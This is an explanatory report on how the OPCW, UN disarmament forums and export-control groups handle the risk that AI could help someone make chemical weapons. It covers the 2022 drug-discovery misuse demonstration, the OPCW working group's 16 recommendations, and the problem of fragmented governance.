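# Coordination among international bodies on AI and chemical weapons risks

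## The chemical weapons ban, dual-use AI and fragmentation

Several international bodies deal with the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone make a chemical weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans these weapons. Diplomats also discuss the risk in United Nations disarmament forums, and it comes up in the newer bodies that governments have set up to deal with AI in general. These bodies differ in membership, expertise and powers, and there is no agreement on which should lead.

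### What the Convention prohibits

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) entered into force in 1997 and has 193 States Parties, meaning states that have accepted its obligations. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own, along with the plants that made them. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, notes that the ban also covers military preparations to use chemical weapons. States Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to do what the Convention prohibits. A state that supplied expertise or software for another country's chemical weapons programme could therefore break the Convention without handling any chemicals itself.

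Each State Party runs a national authority, an office that applies the treaty at home. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists duties as well as prohibitions, including a duty to encourage the peaceful uses of chemistry. Because of those uses, the negotiators could not simply outlaw toxic substances. Industry uses chlorine on a huge scale, for example, but the disarmament website The Trench explains in *What is a chemical weapon?* that chlorine is a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, as an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm.

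The negotiators dealt with this by making the ban depend on purpose. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a purpose the Convention allows and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Specially designed munitions and equipment also count as chemical weapons, either together with the chemicals or separately, so an empty shell or a drum of liquid can break the ban on its own.

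The allowed purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the Convention does not define "chemical weapons purposes". It defines only the permitted purposes, and any other purpose falls under the ban. The same substance can therefore be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Police may use riot control agents, but Article I (in the copy kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University) forbids them as a method of warfare. Nobody can inspect intent directly, so the condition about types and quantities matters in practice. A claim of medical research, for example, is hard to square with a stock far larger than any laboratory could use.

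The Convention needs no amendment to cover a compound that AI proposes and nobody had thought of in 1997, because the criterion covers any toxic chemical, listed or not. A computer design is not yet a chemical, but work towards a weapon may already count as "developing" one.

The Convention's ban covers toxic chemicals whether or not they are listed, but its routine declarations and inspections are more limited in scope. Three schedules list the toxic chemicals and precursors to which particular verification measures apply. The CWC Coalition (2023), a network of non-governmental organisations, told the States Parties that states must declare scheduled chemicals and that OPCW inspectors and laboratories concentrate on them. The schedules date from the Convention's negotiations and reflect the weapons programmes of the twentieth century. Some verification rules extend beyond them. For example,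 the definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes plants that make certain unlisted chemicals with no peaceful use above one tonne a year.

Specialists saw this long before AI became a concern. Pearson (2006), in *The Importance of Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, quoted the view that the general purpose criterion is "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty", and welcomed that the British national authority had begun to discuss how to apply it. Seventeen years later, the CWC Coalition was still asking for guidance on the types-and-quantities condition. Much of the work on unlisted chemicals therefore falls to national governments, which have to consider varied threats. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* mentions state programmes, terrorist and criminal groups, and lone individuals.

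The OPCW has three organs. Every State Party has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets each year, takes the main decisions and reviews scientific developments that could affect the Convention. The Executive Council, whose 41 members the Conference elects from five regional groups, supervises the organisation's work between sessions. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, processes declarations and sends inspectors. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises the Director-General, who can act on its advice within the Secretariat's existing powers and budget but needs the states' approval to go beyond them.

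### Why AI in chemistry is dual-use

Most toxic chemicals are dual-use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, and so is much of the software chemists now use. AI models estimate the properties of compounds that nobody has made yet, suggest ways of making them and, in some laboratories, direct automated equipment. A drug company needs to know early whether a candidate medicine would poison patients. The same knowledge could help someone who wants to poison people, and more accurate predictions are more useful to both, so developers cannot easily remove the harmful use and keep the useful one. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by the organisation's own advisers, says that tools which speed up legitimate research could also reduce the time and expertise needed for misuse.

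A well-known demonstration of how AI in drug discovery could be misused began as a 2021 conference talk. Spiez Convergence, a meeting held in Switzerland every two years on what new science could mean for chemical and biological weapons, invited the drug-development company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about such misuse. The company's researchers, including Urbina and Ekins, had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and they admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare the talk, they tested the idea on their own software. It produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that it rated as highly toxic, in less than six hours according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to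 Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina, Ekins and colleagues published the result in a peer-reviewed commentary in 2022, and they also briefed the White House science office.

The figure of 40,000 shows how quickly software can generate a list of molecules, but not how much closer that list would bring anyone to an attack. The experiment took place entirely on a computer. Nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London pointed out, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction, which could be wrong. To make a weapon, someone would still have to produce the substance in quantity without poisoning themselves, and then turn it into something that works outside a laboratory.

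Urbina and colleagues were only partly reassured by that distance, because they considered the trade in made-to-order chemicals poorly regulated. Their experiment still showed that people with a legitimate business and no previous interest in weapons could get that far within a working day, using a tool they already had. The experiment is now dated and a poor guide to current systems, whose developers test for chemical risk and report on it themselves.

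Most of the researchers' recommendations concerned their own profession, such as better ethical training for science students and more control over access to published models. They also wanted a reporting structure or hotline through which people could alert the authorities to anyone developing toxic molecules for non-therapeutic ends. This is a sensible idea, but it is not obvious who should receive the reports. The police, the national authority under the Convention and an AI regulator would all have some claim to them, and the OPCW would want to know if a case concerned a prohibited weapon.

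### Regime complexes and fragmentation

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, which Raustiala and Victor defined in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which at least five sets of international agreements affected. Some of these agreements came from agriculture and others from trade or nature protection, and different participants had negotiated them in different places. A rule that states agreed in one setting did not automatically apply in another or override what they had agreed there. Raustiala and Victor expected governments to choose whichever forum suited them best (a forum here is any body, series of meetings or treaty process in which states or experts discuss a question).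 They also expected contradictions to accumulate where the agreements met, and negotiators to cover them with broad wording whose meaning states would work out later in practice.

Chemical security, which means preventing the deliberate misuse of toxic chemicals rather than accidents, has its own regime complex. The OPCW verifies the Convention, the UN Security Council requires all states to keep chemical weapons from non-state actors, and customs services monitor the chemical trade under other rules. As early as 2012, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared the "multiple and overlapping institutions" around the Convention and looked for ways to align them with the Convention's aims. One example was the relationship with the World Customs Organization's Green Customs Initiative.

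The lack of a hierarchy among institutions matters more than their number. In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) argue that the politics of a regime complex follow from the lack of any agreed way to decide whose rule prevails. Even two institutions with identical member states can reach different decisions, they argue, because a staff of economists in regular contact with industry will read a rule differently from a staff with an environmental mandate. Chemical weapons inspectors and computer scientists who test AI models seem likely to differ in a similar way, even when the same governments fund both. However, Alter and Raustiala also cite research that found overlap can lead to a stable division of labour instead of conflict over jurisdiction.

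The chemical weapons ban is a treaty with one organisation at its centre, but AI governance is scattered, which makes it harder to coordinate on risks that involve both. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as a regime complex with no central institution. It cites a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 from national authorities.

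Fragmentation is the division of one issue among forums with different members, mandates and rules. In chemical security, it occurs when treaty diplomats in The Hague consider how AI affects the chemical weapons ban while AI bodies elsewhere, with other members and no chemical weapons treaty to apply, consider what their models could do with chemistry. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) uses the term neutrally and describes every area of world politics as fragmented to some extent. *Governance Fragmentation* (Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, 2020) found no generally agreed definition in the literature, although scholars agree that fragmentation comes in degrees.

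The 2009 article by Biermann and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of fragmentation. Fragmentation is synergistic when one core institution includes nearly all countries and the other institutions are closely integrated with it, as with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. It is cooperative when the links are looser but the basic norms do not clash, and conflictive when barely connected institutions pursue incompatible rules and are backed by rival groups of states. AI and chemical weapons look like a cooperative case. No forum disputes the ban, and nearly all states belong to the OPCW, but its links with the AI bodies are new, and the companies that hold much of the evidence about misuse are not parties to the Convention.

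Two practical problems can follow, duplication and gaps. Duplication means that two or more forums do the same work, as would happen if the OPCW and an AI institute each drew up a list of warning signs for the misuse of chemistry software without consulting the other. A gap is a part of the problem that no forum has the mandate, or in practice the means, to handle. A newly designed toxic compound on none of the schedules could fall into a gap, because the ban would cover it as a weapon but routine declarations and inspections might never detect it. Both problems can occur at once if several bodies study the part of the risk that is easiest to study and none of them monitors the rest.

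States have already considered how treaty bodies could work together. The United Kingdom's *Convergence of Science Between International Treaties and Agreements* (2023), a paper for the OPCW's review conference, placed the Convention among many agreements that protect people and the environment from harmful chemicals. It proposed consultations, exchanges of information and documents, technical cooperation and attendance at one another's meetings. AI brings in private companies and bodies with no mandate on chemicals, and a general willingness to exchange information is of limited use with them. A report of suspected misuse may contain a customer's private data or details that would help someone else attempt it. With several bodies each responsible for part of the problem, someone has to decide what to share, with whom and in what form, and whether the recipient can act on it.

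## How the OPCW assesses AI and acts on the advice

The OPCW has followed AI for more than a decade, mainly through its Scientific Advisory Board. In March 2026, the OPCW published a study of about 120 pages by the Board's Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. The study made 16 recommendations, which the group's members had no power to carry out.

### The route from advice to decision

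Advice on AI can pass through five stages, although the Director-General can act on some of it without asking the states for a decision.

| Stage | Who acts and how | Where advice can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI working group | Experts gather evidence and agree recommendations by consensus | The group's mandate lasts one year, and it leaves political questions to others |
| Scientific Advisory Board | Members consider the findings and make recommendations | The Board may not support a recommendation, or may want more work on it |
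| Director-General | Responds to the Board in a note to the Executive Council and directs the Technical Secretariat | The Secretariat may lack the money, staff or powers |
| Executive Council | Member states discuss the note, negotiate draft decisions and prepare the budget | Members may discuss the advice without proposing a decision |
| Conference of the States Parties | States Parties can adopt decisions and the budget | States may disagree, or nobody may put the matter on the agenda |

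The Director-General can set up a temporary working group without a vote because the Board's terms of reference already allow it. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, describes the assessment as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and the States Parties. The group could therefore recommend a new computer system without settling who would pay for it or whether every government would trust it with its data.

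The Director-General passes the Board's advice to the Council in a written response. The Board's 2024 report came out on 31 May, and the Director-General commented on it in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), which reached the Council on 4 July, five days before the Council met. The OPCW (2025) followed the same procedure after the Board's April 2025 session. These responses give Council members the Director-General's view of the advice but do not require any decision.

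Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Council submits a draft programme and budget to the Conference, which adopts it. Recommendations that are expensive to carry out must compete for funding with inspections and the OPCW's other work. States that dislike a recommendation can decline to fund it instead of voting against it.

### How AI reached the agenda

The Board took up AI gradually in its reports for review conferences, the special sessions held about every five years at which States Parties examine how the Convention is working. In its 2012 report, the Board noted that chemical data were becoming easier to obtain and share, and that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing. Its 2018 report included a section on big data, informatics and AI, in which the Board recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields. The Board acted on this in June 2022 with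 a two-day workshop on subjects such as drug discovery and automation. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry and consider its opportunities as well as its risks.

For years, the main advice was to keep monitoring AI. The OPCW became more active in 2024. In April, the Director-General brought ten outside experts to The Hague. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a civil society group concerned with AI and existential risk, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. In June, the Director-General spoke at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and in July he announced the AI working group to the Council.

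From 22 to 24 October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference in Rabat on AI and the Convention. It drew 190 participants from governments, international and non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry. They represented 46 States Parties, just under a quarter of the total, though all five regional groups took part. Participants discussed the risks of AI but also wanted its benefits to reach every region. A note by the OPCW (2025) emphasises that AI could help developing countries carry out the Convention. Many governments see AI as a threat but also want access to it, and this later shaped the working group's proposals on training and assistance.

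The OPCW also started an AI Research Challenge, which has British backing and supports four research projects. The working group expected it to produce useful results on predicting chemical properties and on chemical forensics, which involves finding out where a sample came from.

The working group ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members represented 14 States Parties. Three came from the Board and 12 from outside, including university chemists, military specialists and employees of technology companies. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair.

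The members met informally in January and held their first formal meeting in The Hague in April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). In June they met in Shanghai, at an AI centre that China runs for cooperation with the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). In September they met at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology in the Netherlands (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025).

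Over the year the group heard 26 presentations: three from Secretariat staff, ten from its own members and 13 from invited experts. It met online between March and November, and a smaller team drafted the text in December. The Director-General had asked the group to cover six technical areas, from planning chemical synthesis to training inspectors, and to identify warning signs that might reveal misuse, AI tools that were ready for the OPCW to use, and existing safeguards it could build on.

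### What the working group found

The group's main worry was that AI could reduce the skill that chemical work requires. Making a highly toxic chemical has traditionally required long practical experience as well as materials and equipment. AI tools can now do part of the planning and problem-solving that depended on that experience. The group did not suggest that materials and equipment were no longer obstacles.

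Automated laboratories could add to the problem. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, while a self-driving laboratory uses AI to choose each experiment based on the results of the last. The person giving the instructions may never touch a chemical or buy any equipment, in which case authorities that look for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. The group cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories. Most automated laboratories still belong to advanced research centres, but the group expected them to spread as commercial equipment improves.

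The group based these findings on published research and presentations, not on its own tests. The findings explain how AI could change the risk but do not measure how much it has. The evidence was also getting old by the time states might act on it, because the group heard its last invited speakers in September 2025, 14 months before the Conference of November 2026.

### The 16 recommendations

Recommendations 1 and 2 deal with monitoring. The group wanted the OPCW to keep following AI after the group's mandate ended, through regular staff assessments, meetings of experts, small groups of Board members or a mix of these. It singled out automated laboratories for formal monitoring, including practical exercises and regular contact with the companies and universities developing them.

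Recommendations 3 to 6 concern outreach. In the first of these, the group called for closer ties with other organisations. It also wanted the Secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The Secretariat would tell these companies about the Convention and encourage them to adopt safeguards, but it could not compel them because the OPCW has no authority over software companies. In the other two recommendations, the group proposed partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers, and a list of misuse indicators for national authorities.

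The verification proposals, 7 to 9, address a more basic problem, the lack of structured data. About 90 States Parties submit declarations in six languages about chemicals and facilities. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, including handwriting, which staff have to enter manually. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. As a result, the Secretariat cannot easily search for inconsistencies, such as a mismatch between one country's declared exports of a chemical and another's declared imports.

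The group recommended an AI system to digitise, translate and organise the declarations, with staff checking the results, and suggested piloting it on a small set first. Staff would keep each original as the state submitted it, errors included, so that nobody could later mistake a government's error for one made by the software. In its other two verification recommendations, the group asked the Secretariat to look for further uses of AI in its inspection work, and to test models that help identify chemicals from laboratory and sensor data. The group wanted the OPCW's designated laboratories, which analyse samples for it, to help check such models against established methods.

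Recommendations 10 to 14, on staff, training and preparation, call for data scientists and software engineers, virtual-reality exercises for inspectors, simulations of chemical plants and a secure chatbot with no connection to outside networks. Recommendation 14 proposes using AI to look for dangerous chemicals, and ways of making them, that the schedules do not cover. This could give the OPCW earlier warning of new threats and help states decide whether to amend the schedules. The findings would be very sensitive, because they would also be useful to someone trying to evade the schedules.

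The final two recommendations, 15 and 16, would help States Parties with less experience of AI. The Secretariat would run a training programme covering data management and how to recognise misuse. It would also pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries still developing them. The OPCW has used similar partnerships between chemical laboratories for years.

Half of the recommendations, numbers 7 to 14, understandably concern the OPCW's own tools, staff and working methods, which it can change far more easily than it can influence AI companies. Only recommendation 16 names the States Parties among those who should act, so the Director-General could start on most of the list without a new treaty obligation or political agreement, if funding is available. But the OPCW had asked the group for short-term and long-term actions, and the list is sorted by subject, with no deadlines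 or costs. States will find it hard to judge from the list what the OPCW should do first.

### Which other bodies took part

In Recommendation 3, the group asks the Secretariat to strengthen relationships with "relevant United Nations bodies", along with other multilateral organisations, governments and non-governmental groups. It does not specify which bodies, through what channel or by when. The group's detailed findings partly identify the bodies but give no channel or deadline.

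In the discussion leading up to the recommendation, the group named UNESCO, which adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had already issued its final report and so was an unlikely partner for future work. Outside the UN, the group mentioned the international AI safety summits, a series of meetings on military AI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a foundation in Singapore and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. It proposed no agreement, contact person or timetable for any of them.

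This caution partly reflects the OPCW's lack of a mandate to govern the misuse of AI, which the group accepted in the same passage. The group still wanted the organisation to join discussions of AI rules, particularly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to use existing standards to avoid duplication. It suggested that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for AI used in chemistry. The group did not expect the OPCW to have "a seat at every table", which is sensible for an organisation with few AI specialists, but it did not say which discussions mattered most.

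Very few international organisations took part in the work itself. None of the 15 members came from one. Of the 14 invited speakers whom the OPCW lists, only one did: Paul Schneeweiss of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The other speakers came from universities, companies and a private foundation. Besides the IAEA and UNESCO, the findings mention at least four other intergovernmental bodies:

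- INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and the UN's crime and justice research institute, for their joint guidance on using AI in law enforcement;
- Europol, the European Union's police agency, for its principles on accountability;
- the International Telecommunication Union, for its training courses and technical standards.

The list of abbreviations has no entry for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

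The IAEA influenced the group by far the most, but mostly on office systems. The group studied how the IAEA's inspectors' department handles reports from states, runs an internal chatbot and passes on knowledge when staff leave. This was useful because both organisations handle confidential declarations and need states' trust, but it did little to settle whom the OPCW should talk to about someone misusing an AI model. The group treated the other organisations mainly as sources of guidance too, and left the practical arrangements for working with them to the Secretariat.

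### What followed the report

*OPCW institutional documents*, from the catalogue CBW Events, lists the group's report under 3 March 2026 and the OPCW's press release about it under 11 March, during the Council's session of 10 to 13 March. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) began with a warning that the international disarmament framework was under pressure. The UK welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

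The Board's next session was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026. Under the working group's terms of reference, the Board and the Director-General would then review the group's work and decide whether it should continue. Searches of public sources found neither the Board's report on that session nor the Director-General's response, though both may well exist. Going by the two previous years, a response would have reached the Council in June or July. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over as Director-General in July 2026. She did not commission the study, but the decisions on most of its recommendations now fall to her.

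Her first Council session was in October. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* urged states to update verification "in light of technological developments", but it supported no particular recommendation on AI. The Conference met from 23 to 27 November. On the opening day, the Russian news agency TASS reported in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* that delegates were to debate the 2027 budget, elect 21 Council members, review how states had carried out the Convention in 2025 and discuss peaceful uses of chemistry. The report mentions no separate item on AI.

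By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the States Parties had adopted any of the 16 recommendations. Neither a Conference decision on AI nor the session's final report could be found. Delegates could still raise AI in their national statements, as the United Kingdom did, and the Secretariat may have begun work that needs no decision.

The delay would not be unusual. In April 2023, another of the Board's temporary working groups recommended an informal network of laboratories to analyse biotoxins, which are poisons made by living things. In October 2026, the United Kingdom was supporting a draft decision by the Secretariat to set up a network for the same purpose. By the November Conference, about three and a half years after the recommendation, the Council had unanimously backed a decision on biotoxin analysis. At that pace, the Council would decide on the AI recommendations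 in autumn 2029. One example is a weak basis for a forecast, but AI systems are likely to change much more than laboratory methods in that time.

### What governments and civil society want

The United Kingdom has said most clearly in public what it wants the OPCW to do about AI. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it told delegates in November 2026 that AI could help with verification and peaceful chemistry but might also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat". It wanted the OPCW to prepare for these changes. The UK devoted most of the statement, however, to chemical weapons use, and called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention.

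The United States and the European Union helped fund the working group. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting senior official in the US Department of War, told a chemical weapons conference in London in October 2026 that advanced AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use" (quoted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*). She proposed working more closely with industry. She was speaking for her own team, so her remarks don't reliably show what American diplomats would support in The Hague.

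China hosted the Shanghai meeting, and a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology sat on the working group. The group's work on training for States Parties also drew on an action plan for sharing AI skills that China had presented at the UN in 2024. This suggests that China wants to be involved and is particularly interested in assistance to developing countries. It does not show whether China would accept measures such as closer checks on automated laboratories.

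Civil society groups, which can address the States Parties but cannot vote, have asked the OPCW to act sooner. A month after the Rabat conference, Roul and Kiyaei (2024), in *NGO Statement*, called for proactive measures under the Convention, while accepting that AI could improve verification. A year later, the AiXist Consortium pointed to the Rabat and Berlin conferences, the working group and the AI Research Challenge as signs of growing attention.

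### The budget and the 2028 Review Conference

A lack of money may hold back the recommendations more than any open disagreement about AI. The Conference was considering a revised budget for 2027 after a midterm review of its two-year budget. The United Kingdom supported the revision and welcomed the resources for work in Syria and the return to 241 inspections a year under Article VI, which covers the chemical industry. Its statement did not mention any funding for AI in the revised budget. Inspections and the destruction of old weapons are the OPCW's core duties, and few governments would want to cut them to pay for new software.

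So far, much of the AI work has depended on voluntary contributions. The European Union and the United States paid for the working group's activities, China hosted one of its meetings and the United Kingdom supported the research challenge. Voluntary contributions suit projects that last a year or two, but they are a poor way to pay for data scientists or for a declarations system that staff must maintain for decades and every State Party has to trust. The OPCW group warned that comparable systems in other organisations had needed a substantial initial investment. If the regular budget does not cover such costs, the Secretariat will probably carry out the cheaper recommendations first, such as keeping a list of software vendors or holding workshops.

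The Board's reports to earlier review conferences brought AI to governments' attention, and a report to the Sixth Review Conference in 2028 could turn the group's findings into proposals for all States Parties. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero statement called for "substantial reform" of verification at the conference and asked states to prepare in the meantime. As part of that reform, states could consider whether inspections designed around declared plants still work when customers can order experiments remotely, a question the Director-General cannot settle alone.

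Saving all the recommendations for the 2028 review conference would also be risky. The last two conferences, in 2018 and 2023, ended without an agreed final document, and the dispute over Russia's conduct continues. If the Secretariat can find the money, it could run the small trial of the declarations system before then and show governments how accurate the software is and how well it protects their data.

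## How UN disarmament and non-proliferation forums take up AI

Governments also discuss AI and weapons in several UN forums and in two smaller groupings outside the UN. Few of these forums deal with AI and chemical weapons together. Most work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects.

| Forum and members | Mandate | How it decides | What it produces | AI and weapons of mass destruction |
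|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly; all 193 UN members | Disarmament and international security | Majority vote | Draft resolutions, which do not bind states | Texts on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command |
| UN Security Council; 15 members | International peace and security | Nine votes and no veto | Resolutions that can bind all states | Debates on AI since 2023 |
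| 1540 Committee; the Council's 15 members | Keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors | Consensus | Reviews of national measures, help for states | A general instruction to consider scientific advances |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group; open to all States Parties to that treaty | Strengthening the ban on biological and toxin weapons | Consensus | Recommendations to a review conference | Its Chair's warning about AI-designed viruses |
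| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; 128 states | Limits on particular conventional weapons | Consensus | Protocols and mandates for talks | Autonomous weapons only |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR); no member states | Research on disarmament | States take no decisions there | Studies and meetings | Events on AI tools and biological weapons |
| UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI); no member states | Research on crime and justice | States take no decisions there | Studies and training | Work on terrorist use of AI |
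| Australia Group; 42 states and the European Union | Matching export controls on chemical and biological goods | Consensus | Shared control lists, which members apply through national law | Controls on some software, none designed for general AI models |
| REAIM summits on military AI; governments that choose to attend | Responsible military use of AI | Each state decides whether to endorse | Non-binding declarations | A 2024 call to keep AI from aiding proliferation |

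### The General Assembly and the autonomous weapons talks

The General Assembly's First Committee votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again, usually in December. A majority can use these resolutions to start talks, ask the Secretary-General for a report or show how much support an idea has.

In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, a Dutch and South Korean proposal that asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. In 2025, it agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva in 2026. It also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and another in its series on autonomous weapons.

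These resolutions concern how armed forces use AI, and none is about chemical weapons. The misuse that worries the OPCW's advisers, by contrast, might involve a few people with chemistry software and no military. Poland drafts the Assembly's separate yearly resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is unclear whether any text from the committee's 2026 session linked AI and chemical weapons.

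Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, show how much a forum's decision rule matters. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, even though Russia voted against it. The main negotiations take place in Geneva, where a single objection can block a decision, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

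When the treaty's 128 member states had to decide what to do next in November 2026, nearly 100 wanted legally binding rules soon, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for states to draft such rules within a year, according to Mother Jones (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. On 21 November, delegates agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

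About three-quarters of the members therefore did not get what they wanted. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting still called the mandate a "concrete result". That view has some merit, because binding rules that the main arms producers rejected would not restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons. Human Rights Watch argued, correctly, that the technology was moving much faster than the diplomacy.

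The outcome does not directly affect chemical weapons. A drone that releases a toxic chemical as a weapon already breaks the Convention, however it picks its target. But a proposal for binding limits on AI chemistry tools would probably meet the same difficulty in any forum that requires consensus. The OPCW's Conference of the States Parties also aims for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach one. States that want a decision on AI and chemical weapons probably have a better chance of getting one there.

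### The Security Council and non-state actors

The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, and it did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540. The resolution requires states to outlaw any attempt by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and any help with such an attempt. A non-state actor is a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority. States must also control related materials within their territory and at their borders.

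The resolution is much older than today's AI models, but parts of it apply to them. Its ban on making weapons applies whatever tools are used, so a country that has properly implemented the resolution can already prosecute someone who knowingly uses AI to prepare a chemical attack. The controls on related materials are harder to apply, because they include technology that could help design a weapon only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. A chemistry model that none of these covers would fall outside the controls, even if it could be useful to a terrorist.

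A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees the resolution, with help from a small group of experts. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032. It reviews what states report about their laws and connects governments that need help with those that offer it. It cannot inspect laboratories or punish states.

In resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, the Council told the committee to take account of how non-state actors could exploit rapid advances in science and technology. The instruction does not name AI but is broad enough to include it. The committee could therefore ask governments, without a new mandate, whether their laws cover remote laboratories or chemistry software, but all 15 members would have to agree.

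The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when the Secretary-General warned about combining AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. A new binding resolution on AI would need nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Chemical weapons have been particularly divisive. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint OPCW-UN inquiry into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The existing resolution therefore looks like a more realistic basis for work on AI than a new one.

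### The UN's research institutes

UNIDIR and UNICRI can study a problem before governments agree on what to do about it. UNIDIR, in Geneva, works on disarmament and brings diplomats together with scientists. In August 2026, it held two events with the small office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. UNIDIR (2026) describes a RAND project, discussed at one of the events, that grades AI tools for biology by risk to spot dangerous capabilities early without restricting all research. Speakers also presented early work in Hamburg on using AI to detect when someone has swapped a bacterial strain in an industrial process for a harmful one.

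UNIDIR's account includes no comparable project for chemistry software. A similar scale could help the OPCW decide which tools deserve attention first, a question its AI working group left open. The scale would have to measure different things, because the practical obstacles to making a chemical differ from those to growing a pathogen.

UNICRI, based in Turin, treats the subject as a crime problem. It has a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, where the OPCW is also based, and in 2021 it and the UN's counter-terrorism office published a study of terrorist uses of AI. It has also long supported a European Union programme that helps countries manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. UNICRI is therefore unusual among UN bodies in having worked on both AI and chemical security. Its studies and training can help police and prosecutors, but they place no obligations on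 governments.

### Export controls and military AI outside the UN

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls. It began in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made using ingredients and equipment bought through ordinary trade. Members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, dual-use equipment, and some related software and technology, then require exporters to obtain national licences for them.

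This system is hard to apply to AI models. A customs officer can stop a chemical reactor at a port, but a company can offer an AI model to customers abroad without shipping anything. The group's technology controls also exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research, which protects ordinary science but could make it difficult to control a freely published chemistry model. Members could still try to control specialised models that companies sell privately, but they would need to describe the dangerous capability precisely enough for a licensing official.

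At the 2024 Berlin conference, Gunter Sautter, an arms control official at Germany's foreign ministry, said that governments needed to look at how export control regimes should adapt to AI (Stickings, *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*). He also warned that AI-created pathogens could seriously challenge the ban on biological weapons.

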